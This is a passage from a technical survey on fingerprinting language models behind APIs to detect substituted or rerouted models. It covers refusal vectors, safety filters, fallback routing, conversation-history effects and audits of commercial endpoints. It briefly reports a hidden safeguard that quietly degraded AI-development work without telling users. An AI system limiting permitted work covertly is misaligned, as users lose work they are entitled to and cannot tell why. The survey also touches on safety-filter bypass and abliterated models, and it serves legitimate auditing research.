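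Controversial questions, such as whether climate change is real, apply the same idea in a milder form. Safety training makes the answers predictable, but the model responds in full instead of giving a short refusal, so there is more wording to compare.

Refusals are less useful for identifying a model when the deployer supplies the wording, as in the weather-only system prompt from the Chain & Hash experiments. A business assistant might have a similar rule with a set phrase. The model still writes the refusal, but the phrase mostly reveals the system prompt.

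### Refusal vectors

Refusals can also identify a model from the inside. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, run a model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, and record its internal activations at the last token of each prompt. If $\mu_\ell^{(h)}$ and $\mu_\ell^{(s)}$ are the average activations in layer $\ell$ for the harmful and harmless prompts, the refusal vector for that layer is

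$$\mathbf{r}_\ell = \frac{\mu_\ell^{(h)} - \mu_\ell^{(s)}}{\big\lVert \mu_\ell^{(h)} - \mu_\ell^{(s)} \big\rVert_2}$$

They average these vectors over the middle layers, rescale the result to length 1, and compare two models by the cosine similarity of their fingerprints. Quantised copies had a similarity of 0.97 to 0.99 with the original, and merged models had a similarity of 0.67 to 0.79. The similarity between independently trained models was close to zero. The method assigned all 76 derived models in the test to the correct family out of six. In copies modified to stop refusing, the similarity fell to about 0.5, still far above that of unrelated models.

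The method needs the weights, so a reseller's customer can't use it. Xu and Sheng propose a cryptographic proof that would let an owner publish a hash of the fingerprint without revealing the weights, but the owner would still have to compute the fingerprint from the weights. The perfect score is also weaker evidence for using refusals than it seems, because two other methods with access to the weights, neither based on refusals, were also right every time in a smaller comparison.

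### When a filter answers instead

LLMmap depends heavily on replies that a safety filter is likely to change. When Pasquini and colleagues altered an application's replies to two families of queries, for instance by returning one fixed refusal, accuracy fell by more than half. Queries from other families restored accuracy to about its usual level. They tested this as a deliberate defence against fingerprinting, but a strict safety filter could have a similar effect by accident. The filter would probably reduce accuracy less, because questions about who created the model raise no safety concern.

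Lost information may not explain the whole drop in accuracy, since LLMmap normally reaches 90% with only three queries. The classifier probably also used the altered replies as evidence of the model's identity. A tester who recognises a stock phrase should therefore discard that reply and classify the rest.

In a two-sample test, a filter's stock phrase can cause both false alarms and misses. Suppose the genuine model always gives the same refusal to one of 25 prompts, and the endpoint's filter always replaces that refusal with a stock phrase. With the exact-match kernel from the yes-or-no example, this prompt has a discrepancy of 2, the maximum, which adds 0.08 to the average over all 25. That is more than the 0.045 caused by halving the temperature in that example, so the test could easily flag an honest provider. But if the same filter is applied to both the reference model and a substitute,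 their responses to blocked prompts are identical, so those prompts can't reveal the substitution.

Some services label replies that come from a safety filter. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a safety classifier declines a request before any output, the service returns an empty reply with the stop reason "refusal", usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". A script that saves only the text would record an empty string. Anthropic also warns that the model's own refusals can carry the same stop reason, so the tester should save the category too. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), records classifier refusals under a separate stop reason, "content_filter".

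Other services replace the answer with a message. OpenAI lists "This content can't be shown" among its messages and notes that some models or app versions may use older wording. Such a phrase might narrow down the software behind a service, but a reseller could easily copy it. A reseller could also remove the labels and pass on only the text.

Filters sometimes cut off a reply partway through. The model wrote the remaining text, but the filter determined its length, which affects any method that compares whole answers. Anthropic advises developers to discard these partial replies.

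### Leaving refusals out

A tester can also leave refusals out of the fingerprint. Bruckner sorts every reply into one of four classes (valid, invalid, refusal or empty) and compares only the valid ones, so that a change in the safety layer doesn't change the fingerprint. He notes that refusal rates are a weak sign of identity, so this method discards some information. The loss is small with his one-word questions, since 97.6% of all replies were valid.

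Whether this leaves the fingerprint intact depends on the filter. If $b(y)$ is the probability that the filter blocks answer $y$, the answers that get through follow the distribution

$$P(y \mid \text{not blocked}) = \frac{P(y)\,\big(1-b(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} P(y')\,\big(1-b(y')\big)}$$

A filter that checks only the prompt blocks every answer with the same probability, so the factor $1-b$ cancels and the remaining answers still follow the model's own distribution. A filter that checks the output can distort that distribution. If a model gives three answers 60%, 30% and 10% of the time and the filter always blocks the last, the shares become 67%, 33% and 0%. An output filter is unlikely to block answers to questions about colours and animals, but it may block some longer answers.

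Someone monitoring an endpoint for changes should keep the refusals and track them separately from the valid answers. If the refusal rate rises from 2% to 10% while the valid answers still match the reference, a new filter is a more likely cause than new weights.

### Probes that filters let through

Harmless probes avoid many refusals. Pasquini and colleagues also tried random everyday prompts, such as requests to rewrite a sentence or summarise a paragraph. These reached high accuracy too, but needed more queries than the specialised probes.

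Harmless prompts can still fail if a service answers questions on only one subject. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) assumes that the service has filters, so it uses another language model to write probes that suit the service's subject. Each probe is a question that should lead to one stable line of explanation, such as a product comparison with fixed requirements.

AdaptPrint then compares the service with a pool of known models in three ways:

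1. It sends every candidate the same question and compares the replies.
2. It gives each candidate the first part of the service's reply, asks for the rest, and compares the continuation with what the service actually wrote. It does this from three different points and keeps the two best scores.
3. It writes a follow-up question based on the service's reply. The service and the candidates all answer it with the earlier exchange in view.

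The second and third comparisons give the candidates text shaped by the service's hidden system prompt, so the candidates don't need the prompt itself. In a preliminary experiment with four open models, each model generally assigned its own replies a higher probability than the other three did. To score two replies, AdaptPrint gives equal weight to their similarity in meaning and their overlap in short word sequences. The overlap is the number of distinct sequences that occur in both replies, divided by the number that occur in at least one.

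Li and colleagues tested 12 models under 18 system prompts, with 27 candidates. Using three initial questions, AdaptPrint identified the right model 80.6% of the time and ranked it in the top three 90.3% of the time. With a single question, accuracy was between 56% and 66%. Each initial question requires two requests to the service and five to every candidate. A full test cost about $0.044 on average.

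In the same setting, LLMmap scored 36.6% and ZeroPrint, a method based on code-completion prompts, scored 48.1%. Both had references from only one general system prompt. When Li and colleagues gave them references from the other system prompts and reduced the candidates to the 12 tested models, LLMmap rose to 57.4% and ZeroPrint to 78.2%, compared with 87.0% for AdaptPrint. Much of the original gap therefore probably came from the limited references.

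The researchers also ran each method's probes through three filters. One screens for prompt injection (text meant to override the deployer's instructions), one for attempts to get around a model's safety training, and one for questions outside the service's subject. The table shows how many probes each filter stopped.

| Filter | LLMmap | MMD test | ZeroPrint | AdaptPrint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 3 of 8 | 0 of 25 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 48 |
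| Attempts to bypass safety training | 4 of 8 | 0 of 25 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 48 |
| Off-topic questions | 133 of 144 | 399 of 450 | 112 of 180 | 3 of 54 |

The MMD test's prompts, which come from Wikipedia, never triggered the two security filters, but the topic filter blocked 89% of them. Whether a prompt gets through to a specialised assistant can therefore depend more on its relevance than on its harmlessness. An output filter flagged about 1% of AdaptPrint's replies, and most of the flagged replies came from medical and fitness services.

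These are counts of blocked probes, and Li and colleagues didn't measure how often each method identifies the right model behind a working filter. AdaptPrint could be vulnerable there because all three comparisons start from the service's first reply. If a filter replaces that reply with a stock phrase, the continuation and the follow-up both build on that phrase. One safeguard is to name no model when the two best candidates score almost equally, as they often should when the reply doesn't help identify the model.

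### Requests that go to another model

AdaptPrint also assumes that one model answers throughout the test, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that routing between models makes it less reliable. Some providers now route requests this way for safety reasons. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor). The less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests, and the user received a notice. Anthropic reported that the classifiers sometimes flagged harmless requests but acted in fewer than 5% of sessions.

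That figure describes ordinary use, and a test that deliberately includes harmful requests should trigger the classifiers much more often. Suppose a tester sends Fable 5 such a request and Opus 4.8 answers it. An accurate fingerprint would identify Opus 4.8, a weaker model than the one requested, just as it would if a reseller had substituted it. The tester can't distinguish the two cases from the text alone. Doing so requires the notice or the response field that names the model, and a reseller may pass on neither.

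The rules have since become more complicated. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which also covers Fable 5.2, lists Opus 5 as the current fallback for biology and some work on developing AI models, and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. Requests that try to extract the model's reasoning get no fallback. Switching is on by default in Anthropic's apps but off in its API until the developer configures it, so the same probe could produce an Opus answer in an app and an empty reply through the API.

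A harmless probe can trigger these rules too, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. Anthropic warns developers that a system prompt instruction to write out reasoning before answering can trigger the block on extracting reasoning. Many application wrappers contain a similar instruction.

One flagged probe can also change which model answers the probes after it. In the apps, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. In the API, once a conversation has fallen back, later requests in it can go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. If a tester sends eight probes in one conversation and the third triggers a switch, Opus may answer the last six. If each probe had its own conversation, Opus would answer only the third. When the API streams a reply as the model writes it, the fallback model can take over partway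 through, leaving a single reply with text from two models.

Which prompts show a mismatch can help distinguish a safety rule from a dishonest provider. Let $D$ be the discrepancy between the named model and the other model, and suppose it is the same for every prompt. If a safety rule always reroutes the same eighth of the prompts, the average discrepancy is $D/8$, all of it from those sensitive prompts. If a provider instead sends a random eighth of all requests to the other model, every prompt has a discrepancy of $D/64$, because the discrepancy grows with the square of the share of requests rerouted. A mismatch confined to security and biology questions therefore suggests a safety rule, though a dishonest provider could also choose requests by topic.

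OpenAI has used similar rules. Its post *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that OpenAI would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch applies to individual messages and that ChatGPT will name the active model when asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a system in the programming tool Codex that sends requests flagged for cybersecurity to GPT-5.2. Repeated flags can lead it to reroute all of an account's requests, so a tester who sends many suspicious probes could also change the model that answers the harmless ones.

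Notices make these switches easy to recognise, but providers don't always give them. Anthropic originally included a safeguard in Fable 5 that limited its effectiveness on some AI development work, without telling users. Willison reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic apologised after protests and replaced the safeguard with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. While the hidden version was active, a tester could have found a real difference in the answers without being able to learn its cause.

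Choosing probes that suit the service doesn't always avoid rerouting. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, so if a developer had built a medical assistant on it and turned fallbacks on, AdaptPrint's harmless, relevant questions could have been rerouted to Opus. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a new classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in August 2026. If 20 biology probes had all gone to Opus before the update, and the same reduction applied to them, Fable would have answered about 17 afterwards. A monitor would have detected a large change even though Fable's weights hadn't changed.

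It is unclear how many false alarms such an update causes in practice. Anthropic measured fallbacks rather than fingerprints, and neither Pasquini and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested their methods before and after a policy change. One could measure the effect directly by sending the same harmless and sensitive probes before and after an announced update and recording the name of the model that answered each one.

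## Experiments with conversation history and retrieved text

Like a system prompt, the earlier turns of a conversation reach the model as text in front of the newest message. But the history also contains answers, from the same model or from another one, and it grows with every turn. With $h$ for the history and $x$ for the newest message, the tester samples a reply $y$ from

$$P(y \mid h, x)$$

Testers usually collect their references in fresh conversations, where the history $h$ is empty. Tian measured the errors this causes when the tested conversation already has a history. The test can miss a substitute model because it imitates the earlier replies, and it can raise a false alarm because the genuine model's answers change as its history grows.

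### Switching models partway through

Many model APIs don't store conversations between requests, so the customer's software resends the whole conversation every time, and later turns cost more than early ones. In Tian's eight-turn dialogues, turns 5 to 8 accounted for 79% of all input tokens. A reseller that used the genuine model for the first four turns and a cheaper one for the rest would save 52% to 61% of its bill.

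The study used 13 models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were the models the customer pays for. The substitutes included cheaper models from the same developers (Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, MiniMax M3 and several open models. Each dialogue began with a real request from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. A small Llama model wrote the later user messages before the tested models ran, so every tested model received the same messages. Tian preregistered the main tests, fixing the hypotheses before generating the data.

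A text classifier scored each reply by the logarithm of the odds that the claimed model wrote it:

$$s = \log\frac{P(\text{claimed})}{1-P(\text{claimed})}$$

Tian set the threshold so that about 5% of the genuine model's replies would fall below it, but 6% to 10% did. The table shows how often the classifier detected the substitute from its reply at turn 5.

| Genuine model and substitute | Substitute wrote every turn | Substitute took over at turn 5 | Same, with a retrained classifier |
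|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, Haiku | 87% | 54% | 62% |
| Sonnet, DeepSeek | 97% | 72% | 83% |
| Sonnet, MiniMax | 97% | 55% | 55% |
| Sol, Luna | 97% | 94% | 96% |
| Sol, DeepSeek | 98% | 92% | 96% |
| Sol, MiniMax | 68% | 45% | 57% |

The retrained classifier was also trained on dialogues in which the model changed. This helped with DeepSeek but did little for Haiku. It did not help when MiniMax replaced Sonnet, probably because the training data did not include MiniMax. A customer rarely knows which substitutes to include in the training data.

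Substitutes for Sol lost less of their own style, at least by this classifier's measure. A simpler classifier based on word and character sequences did badly with both genuine models. When DeepSeek was substituted for Sol, the simpler classifier's detection rate fell from 83% to 43%.

### What the substitute picks up

When the substitute took over a conversation, its score rose by 6.5 on average, which multiplies the odds in favour of the genuine model by about 680. To find out why, Tian kept the newest message the same and changed only the first four turns.

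- When another model restated the genuine model's replies in its own words, the shift fell by 2.7 or 4.3, depending on which model did the restating.
- When open substitutes restated the replies themselves, their shift fell by 3.6.
- When a third model rewrote the replies in its own style, the log-odds that this third model had written the continuation rose by 2.0, a sevenfold increase in the odds.
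- Removing headings, bold type and other markdown formatting accounted for 63% of the shift for substitutes from the same developer, but only 23% for open models.

The rewriting by a third model is the best evidence that style causes the effect, because the continuation moves towards that third model. If models simply behave differently when they continue their own text, that would explain the result for self-written restatements but not this shift.

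However, two annotators found that 6% to 18% of the paraphrases lost important content. Under a stricter rule that excluded short paraphrases, the third-model effect fell from 2.0 to 1.1, which still corresponds to a threefold increase in the odds. Tian also tried to vary content and style separately by asking editor models to imitate a given style. Tian abandoned that experiment because the edited texts' scores differed by at most 1.5, whereas the original texts' scores had differed by 15 to 24.

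Copying explains little of the shift. Only 1.3% of the eight-word sequences in DeepSeek's replies also appeared in the history, and masking them left the shift unchanged. The influence also depends on which model wrote the history. Given only the continuation, a classifier identified that model from ten candidates 30% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

Six turns after the switch, the shift was still 6.2. It was only 1.5 on an unrelated new task, so a tester could probably recover some of the lost signal by changing the subject. Conversation history also affects some models more than others. When continuing an open model's conversation, Sonnet shifted by 4.0 and Sol by only 0.2, while open models given another model's history shifted by 6.8 to 12.9.

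### Honest models on long histories

Random-number probes avoid the imitation problem, apparently because a substitute that imitates the genuine model's style still doesn't choose the same random digits. Tian copied each conversation at turn 5 and asked the model to flip a coin or pick a digit, an integer or a ten-digit string. With a threshold set on fresh conversations, these probes detected every substitute, whether or not it had taken over from the genuine model.

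At the same threshold, the probes also flagged honest models running on their own long histories. They flagged Gemma-3-27B in 100% of sessions, MiniMax in 53%, Haiku in 34%, Sonnet in 28%, Qwen3-32B in 24%, and each of the other four models in at most 15%. Gemma gave 3 as its random digit in 94% of cases in fresh conversations, but gave 7 in 77% of cases after a long conversation.

Other tests did worse. LLMmap's queries flagged honest models in 35% to 100% of long sessions, partly because the answers referred to the earlier conversation. The MMD two-sample test rejected each of the nine models in 55% to 100% of repetitions, compared with 1% to 11% when both sets of answers came from fresh conversations.

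Setting the threshold using official answers to similar long histories removes most of these false alarms, and the random-number probes still catch 89% to 100% of substitutes. However, a reseller can recognise the probes and send them to the genuine model.

A long history can weaken some signals and strengthen others. White and colleagues, who try to recognise chatbots that share a system prompt, split 24-turn conversations into groups of three turns. Their model reached an AUC of 0.87 on groups from the first six turns and 0.77 on later ones. A majority vote over the later groups raised their AUC to 0.81. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) found in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* that models become more distinctive after the first exchange. They gave five models maths problems and then asked "Are you sure?" GPT-4o kept more than 99% of its correct answers,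 while a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output kept 57%.

These findings are compatible because White and colleagues' model compares the content and wording of ordinary replies, while the question about certainty elicits different reactions from different models. This follow-up question could make a good probe because real users often ask it.

A model owner can also plant a fingerprint that depends on the conversation history. *CTCC* (2025) uses a relation between several turns as the trigger, so no single message contains it. This makes the trigger harder to spot, but the fingerprint would probably fail if a service shortened or summarised the earlier turns.

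### Giving the genuine model the same history

Tian's remedy, called LINEUP, is to collect the reference from the genuine model on the very conversation under test. It works as follows:

1. At the turn to be checked, the tester takes the conversation as it stands, including any replies the reseller has already written, and sends it with the newest message to the official service $m$ times.
2. A classifier scores the reseller's reply and the $m$ official replies by how much each resembles the claimed model.
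3. The tester ranks the reseller's reply among the others, using a random number $V$ between 0 and 1 to break ties and to spread the ranks evenly. If $a$ official replies score lower than the reseller's and $b$ score the same, the rank is

$$u_t = \frac{a + V(b+1)}{m+1}$$

4. After $k$ turns, the tester combines the ranks with Fisher's method and reports a substitution if the sum is too large:

$$F = -2\sum_{t=1}^{k} \log u_t$$

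For example, suppose four official replies score 2.1, 0.8, −0.5 and −3.0, and the reseller's reply scores −1.4. One official reply scores lower and none ties, so $u_t = (1+V)/5$. With $V = 0.5$, $u_t$ is 0.3, which is not suspicious.

An honest reply is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, as in the rank test of Zhu and colleagues, so $u_t$ is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the classifier measures. A poor classifier therefore weakens the test but doesn't cause extra false alarms. Unlike the rank test, LINEUP needs no local copy of the model.

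A single turn can't provide much evidence. If the reseller's reply scores lowest of the five, then $u_t = V/5$, which is below 0.05 only when $V$ is below 0.25. Even a substitute that always scored lowest would fail a one-turn test at the 5% level in only 25% of sessions. In general, a one-turn test at level $\alpha$ can detect a substitute in at most a fraction $(m+1)\alpha$ of sessions.

Combining several turns can exceed that limit. With four turns, the test rejects when $F$ is above 15.5, the 95% point of a chi-squared distribution with eight degrees of freedom. The table compares the detection rate Tian observed on the closed models with the highest possible rate, which would require a substitute that always came last.

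| Official replies per turn | Highest possible rate after four turns | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 29% |
| 2 | 57% | 51% |
| 4 | 96% | 82% |

The observed rate in the first row is slightly above the maximum by chance. The difference in the last row shows that the substitutes didn't always come last.

In the preregistered test with four official replies per turn, LINEUP wrongly rejected 5.6% of 160 honest sessions and detected 81% of 240 sessions with a substitute. (The 82% in the table comes from a later analysis with new random numbers.) Detection ranged from 57% when MiniMax replaced Sol to 97% when Luna or DeepSeek did. Checking four turns takes 16 official calls, which cost about $0.45 for Sonnet and $0.12 for Sol, so a customer who uses a reseller to save money could afford to check only a sample of conversations. The reseller sees only ordinary messages and can't tell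 which ones the customer is checking.

Most of the improvement probably comes from the matched references rather than the ranking. An ordinary classifier reached 77% on the same sessions when Tian set its threshold using honest sessions collected at the same time and with the same settings. Few customers would have such data. A version of LINEUP that replaced the rank with an MMD statistic on numerical representations of the replies caught every substitute after four turns, with 5% false alarms.

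### Settings, timing and evasion

LINEUP's guarantee holds only if the reseller's replies and the official ones are generated with the same sampling settings and amount of reasoning. In tests on open models, the main classifier-based version rejected 0% to 14% of honest sessions when they used a different temperature, a new system prompt or 8-bit weights. A version that scored replies by their likelihood under the genuine model rejected every session when the temperature changed. The classifier is the better choice for a customer who only wants to know which model is answering.

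Tian also recommends collecting the official replies within the same minute as the reseller's. In an earlier run, the official replies came two to four days late, and LINEUP rejected 3 of 24 honest Sonnet sessions. This is weak evidence that the delay mattered, because a valid 5% test would reject at least 3 of 24 about 12% of the time, and the earlier run also used more reasoning. How long references stay valid is still unknown.

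A reseller can make detection harder by switching models less often. LINEUP detected 78% to 79% of sessions after eight turns when the reseller replaced each later reply with a probability of one half, but about 35% when the probability was one quarter. A reseller that knows the scoring method can also generate eight replies with the substitute and send the one that looks most genuine. This lowered detection on open models from 90% to 78% but multiplies the substitute's output cost by eight.

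### Real users and other models

The main reason to be careful with these numbers is that the simulated users didn't react to the assistant's replies, whereas a real user might complain, change the subject or ask for a different format. However, a simulated user that did react produced a shift of the same size. When Tian replayed 60 real WildChat conversations with open models, the shift was about the same as in the simulated dialogues for one pair of models and somewhat smaller for another. For the other two pairs, it fell from 8.4 to 4.4 and from 8.1 to 2.4. Style inheritance may therefore be a smaller problem in practice than in the simulated dialogues. LINEUP still detected 85% of the substitutes in the WildChat conversations and rejected 7% of honest sessions.

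Even the real messages were written in response to ChatGPT, not to the models in the test. The 81% detection rate is an average over six pairs that Tian chose, with only two genuine models, both at low reasoning effort. The rate could be quite different for another model or for the substitute a reseller actually chooses. Repeating the test with live users and other claimed models would be more informative than simulating more dialogues.

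### Facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

*KBF* presents probes whose answers change less when the conversation history changes. The probes are questions about facts that a model can only just recall. Most models agree on well-known facts, and a model asked about a very obscure fact often gives a different guess each time. For some facts between these extremes, a model keeps giving the same answer, sometimes a wrong one, that other models often don't give. In a test of four models, each model repeated 84% to 93% of its own answers to such questions, while the other models matched 44% to 79% of them.

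The auditor prepares and uses the probes in four steps:

1. The official model proposes facts with numerical values in fields such as chemistry, biology and programming.
2. The auditor turns each fact into a sentence with a blank, such as "The boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane at 1 atm is", and asks the model to complete it several times with different prompts or settings. Only facts with consistent answers remain. The auditor can also discard those that a small, cheap model answers in the same way.
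3. The auditor asks the official model all the remaining questions again and counts the mismatches with its earlier answers. From this count comes $p_0$, a 99% upper confidence bound on the model's rate of disagreement with itself.
4. The auditor sends the questions to the suspect endpoint. If $k$ of its $n$ valid answers don't match, the auditor calculates

$$p = \Pr(X \ge k), \qquad X \sim \text{Binomial}(n, p_0)$$

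and flags the endpoint if $p$ is below 0.05.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, gave inconsistent answers to about three of its 224 probes (1.3%). This gives a bound of roughly 4.4%, and the test flags an endpoint with 16 or more mismatches, about 7% of the answers. An honest provider's answers can therefore differ somewhat for reasons the auditor didn't anticipate without being flagged.

*KBF* reports that, across 16 commercial endpoints, the test detected all 155 substitutions by a model in the same or a lower price tier, with no false alarms in 16 trials. New probe sets for 28 endpoints also produced no false alarms. With none in 44 trials, the true rate could still be up to about 6.6%. An audit cost at most $0.67, excluding one-off preparation.

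Tian tested a smaller version of these probes on long conversation histories. With the method's own rule, the test flagged 3% of honest sessions and 97% of substitutes that had taken over a conversation. With a threshold set directly on fresh sessions, it flagged honest Gemma in 25% of long sessions and honest Qwen3 in 11%. The history had therefore changed the honest models' answers, but the method's own rule has a wider margin, so it rarely flagged them.

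That margin was unusually large. Gemma's and Qwen3's answers differed from their stored ones about a fifth of the time or more, and their bounds were 26% and 23%. A bound of 4.4% might leave less room for the effects of a long conversation, so the result may not hold for closed models. The method also needs enough stable facts. Tian found 118 each for Gemma and Qwen3 but only six for OLMo, too few to use.

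### Retrieved documents

The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that retrieved text can stop a fingerprint from appearing, and retrieval lowered detection in the LeaFBench comparison.

*KBF* compared several methods on five models under six configurations, two of which combined retrieved text with a role such as medical triage. In those two, the knowledge-boundary probes detected all 20 substitutions and flagged none of the ten honest endpoints. The MMD test flagged all ten, and LLMmap flagged seven. Retrieval was probably not the main cause of these false positives, because the MMD test also flagged four of five honest endpoints in the plain configuration, and LLMmap flagged three.

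A further check covered 16 models under five configurations, including role prompts, step-by-step reasoning and retrieval. It produced two false alarms in 80 trials, both for GLM-4.7-Flash, which gives inconsistent answers to 16% of its probes.

Knowledge-boundary probes should be most vulnerable when the search component finds the fact being tested. A model that always gives the same wrong boiling point would then give the right one, and the auditor would count a mismatch. *KBF* treats an endpoint with hidden retrieval as different from one without it, which is reasonable if the customer paid for the bare model. LINEUP has a related problem, because only the provider can see the documents, so the tester can't send them to the official model.

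### Agents that use tools

In a coding agent, much of the history consists of files, commands and test results. The harness, which is the software that runs the agent, offers tools to the model, carries out its requests and returns the results. Pasquini and colleagues, in their work on agentic attacks, found that harnesses differ most in how they alter tool output before the model reads it. Some also remove old output from the history, so the model has to fetch it again. The same model can therefore behave differently in two harnesses.

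Some fingerprints survive this well. *KBF* sent its questions through the coding agents Claude Code, OpenClaw and Codex, in four combinations of agent and model, and flagged none. OpenClaw adds about 30 kilobytes of instructions, and its sessions had mismatch rates near 5%, compared with 0.45% in Claude Code. Choices between equivalent tools are also fairly stable. *AgentProv* added three system prompts to five small models and wrongly flagged one of the 15 combinations, while the MMD test flagged ten and the rank test of Zhu and colleagues flagged eight. A system prompt of a single space made the MMD test reject three of the five models.

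Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, identify the model from how it works through small programming tasks. Their method, LIDAR, uses three tasks, each in two versions:

- The agent fixes a bug, with or without an instruction to run the tests before finishing. This shows whether it checks its work unprompted.
- The agent runs a test script that either works normally or fails once with a temporary error. It may retry at once, look for the cause or change the code.
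- The agent follows a specification that either agrees with the supplied tests or conflicts with one of them.

The six runs produce 272 measurements, such as whether the agent tested its code after the last edit. In one example of the first task, DeepSeek V4-Pro edited the file and replied, Kimi K2.7 reread the changed file before replying, and MiniMax M3 looked at related code and ran the tests.

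With 24 candidate models, LIDAR identified the right one 91% of the time in OpenCode, 96% in mini-swe-agent and 99% in OpenHands. Through the same harnesses, LLMmap's accuracy was 45% to 57% and the MMD test's was 67% to 81%. When the experiments included models without references, LIDAR correctly identified 71% to 76% of the known models and misidentified 12% to 15% of the unknown ones as a known model.

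LIDAR needs separate references for each harness, so it suits a developer who runs the agent locally and buys only the model from a reseller. Because each task starts in a fresh session and uses one model throughout, the results don't show whether LIDAR would detect a model switch in the middle of a long task.

Such a switch could well hide the substitute, because working habits are contagious too. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, let one model take over another's shopping, travel-planning or search tasks together with the full record of earlier sessions. For a habit such as the length of search queries, they compared the average for the earlier model alone ($v_X$), the later model alone ($v_Y$) and the later model after the takeover ($v_{X\to Y}$):

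$$\pi = \frac{v_{X\to Y} - v_Y}{v_X - v_Y}$$

If the earlier model used eight words per query, and the later one used four on its own and seven after taking over, $\pi$ would be 0.75. In the shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned budgets and checking less often after it inherited the record of the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, and the smaller model mentioned them more often after inheriting the larger one's record. A cheap substitute that inherits the genuine model's record might therefore check its code as often as the genuine model had, which would blur some of the differences LIDAR measures.

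Summarising the record before the takeover greatly reduced this effect, but it also removed much of the benefit to the weaker model. When Qwen3.5-4B took over from Qwen3.5-27B, it completed 28.6% of the remaining tasks with the full record and 14.7% with a summary. A reseller trying to hide a weaker substitute would therefore have reason to pass on the full record, both to preserve this effect and to help the substitute complete more tasks.

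Comparing the suspect with the genuine model on the same record might solve this problem for agents as well. In a small trial on open models, Tian tested LINEUP with an agent-style system prompt of about 2,000 tokens with tool definitions. LINEUP detected 81% of substitutes after four turns and rejected 3% of honest sessions. But only 1% of the replies called a tool, and no tool ran, so the trial mostly tested how well LINEUP works with a long system prompt.

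## Audits of commercial services at one point in time

In laboratory experiments, researchers know which model produced each answer because they run it themselves or call its official service. Auditors of commercial services rarely know this, but they test real providers, which choose their own system prompts, sampling settings and software. Their audits therefore measure how much these choices disturb fingerprints in practice, but they usually don't establish how many of the flagged endpoints served the wrong model.

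The headline result of an audit is usually the share $r$ of endpoints that it flags. If a share $\pi$ of endpoints serve a substitute, and the test has detection rate $d$ and false-positive rate $f$, then on average

$$r = \pi d + (1-\pi) f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi = \frac{r-f}{d-f}$$

The audit measures only $r$. Auditors have to take $d$ and $f$ from controlled tests, and the real false-positive rate can be much higher than $f$ in settings those tests didn't cover.

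### Llama endpoints in 2024

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues ran their MMD test on 31 endpoints at nine providers. The endpoints served four Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters. The researchers ran each test ten times at a 1% significance level, using the 32-bit and 16-bit references described earlier. Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed, meaning that at least half of their runs rejected both references.

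Perplexity failed on all four models, Amazon Bedrock on three, Groq on two, and Fireworks and Replicate on one each. Azure, Anyscale, Deepinfra and Together AI passed every test. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI. The team disclosed this and did not share the results with any provider before publication.

The outcome depended on the prompts. Three of the 11 endpoints passed when asked to continue Wikipedia paragraphs and failed only on coding problems or general instructions. The researchers used only Wikipedia prompts for the 70-billion-parameter models, so more of those endpoints might have failed a broader test.

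Some deviations were as large as a change of model. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B had an MMD of 0.03 from the 32-bit reference, the same distance as between Llama-3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its answers varied less than the reference's, and in one published example all three of its continuations named the same publisher and year. The right weights could produce the same pattern if run at a lower temperature than the researchers had requested, so the result doesn't prove that Perplexity had swapped the model. The audit shows that about a third of these endpoints answered differently from Meta's weights, but it doesn't identify the cause.

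### One-word answers from 165 models

Bruckner's July 2026 audit covered many more models with much simpler probes. He used ten tasks: a random number from 1 to 100, a random number from 1 to 10, a random letter, word, colour, animal and city, a favourite number, a favourite colour, and a coin flip. He posed each task in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, for 40 prompts in total. The marketplace OpenRouter passed the requests to the providers. Most models answered each prompt 30 times at temperature 1 and three times at temperature 0, but the most expensive ones answered only 15 times at temperature 1. The 326,047 responses cost $34.44.

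The answers were far from random. When asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max returned 42 all 30 times, while GPT-4o mostly returned 42, 37 or 57. On a typical prompt, a model gave its most common answer 71% of the time.

Bruckner compared models with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two lists of answer frequencies $p$ and $q$ with average $m = (p+q)/2$, it is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

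The divergence is 0 when the frequencies are identical and 1 when the two models never give the same answer. If one model always outputs 42 and another outputs 42 half the time and 37 the other half, the divergence is 0.31. The distance between two models is the average divergence over all prompts for which both gave at least ten valid answers.

To measure how well this distance verifies a model's identity, Bruckner split each model's answers into two halves. He compared each half with the other half from the same model and with halves from the other 164 models. At the threshold that gave the 7.3% error rate mentioned earlier, about 12 of the 165 same-model comparisons would fail, and about 2,000 of the 27,060 comparisons between different models would pass. The error rate rose to 10.6% with eight prompts instead of 40, and to 23.3% with one.

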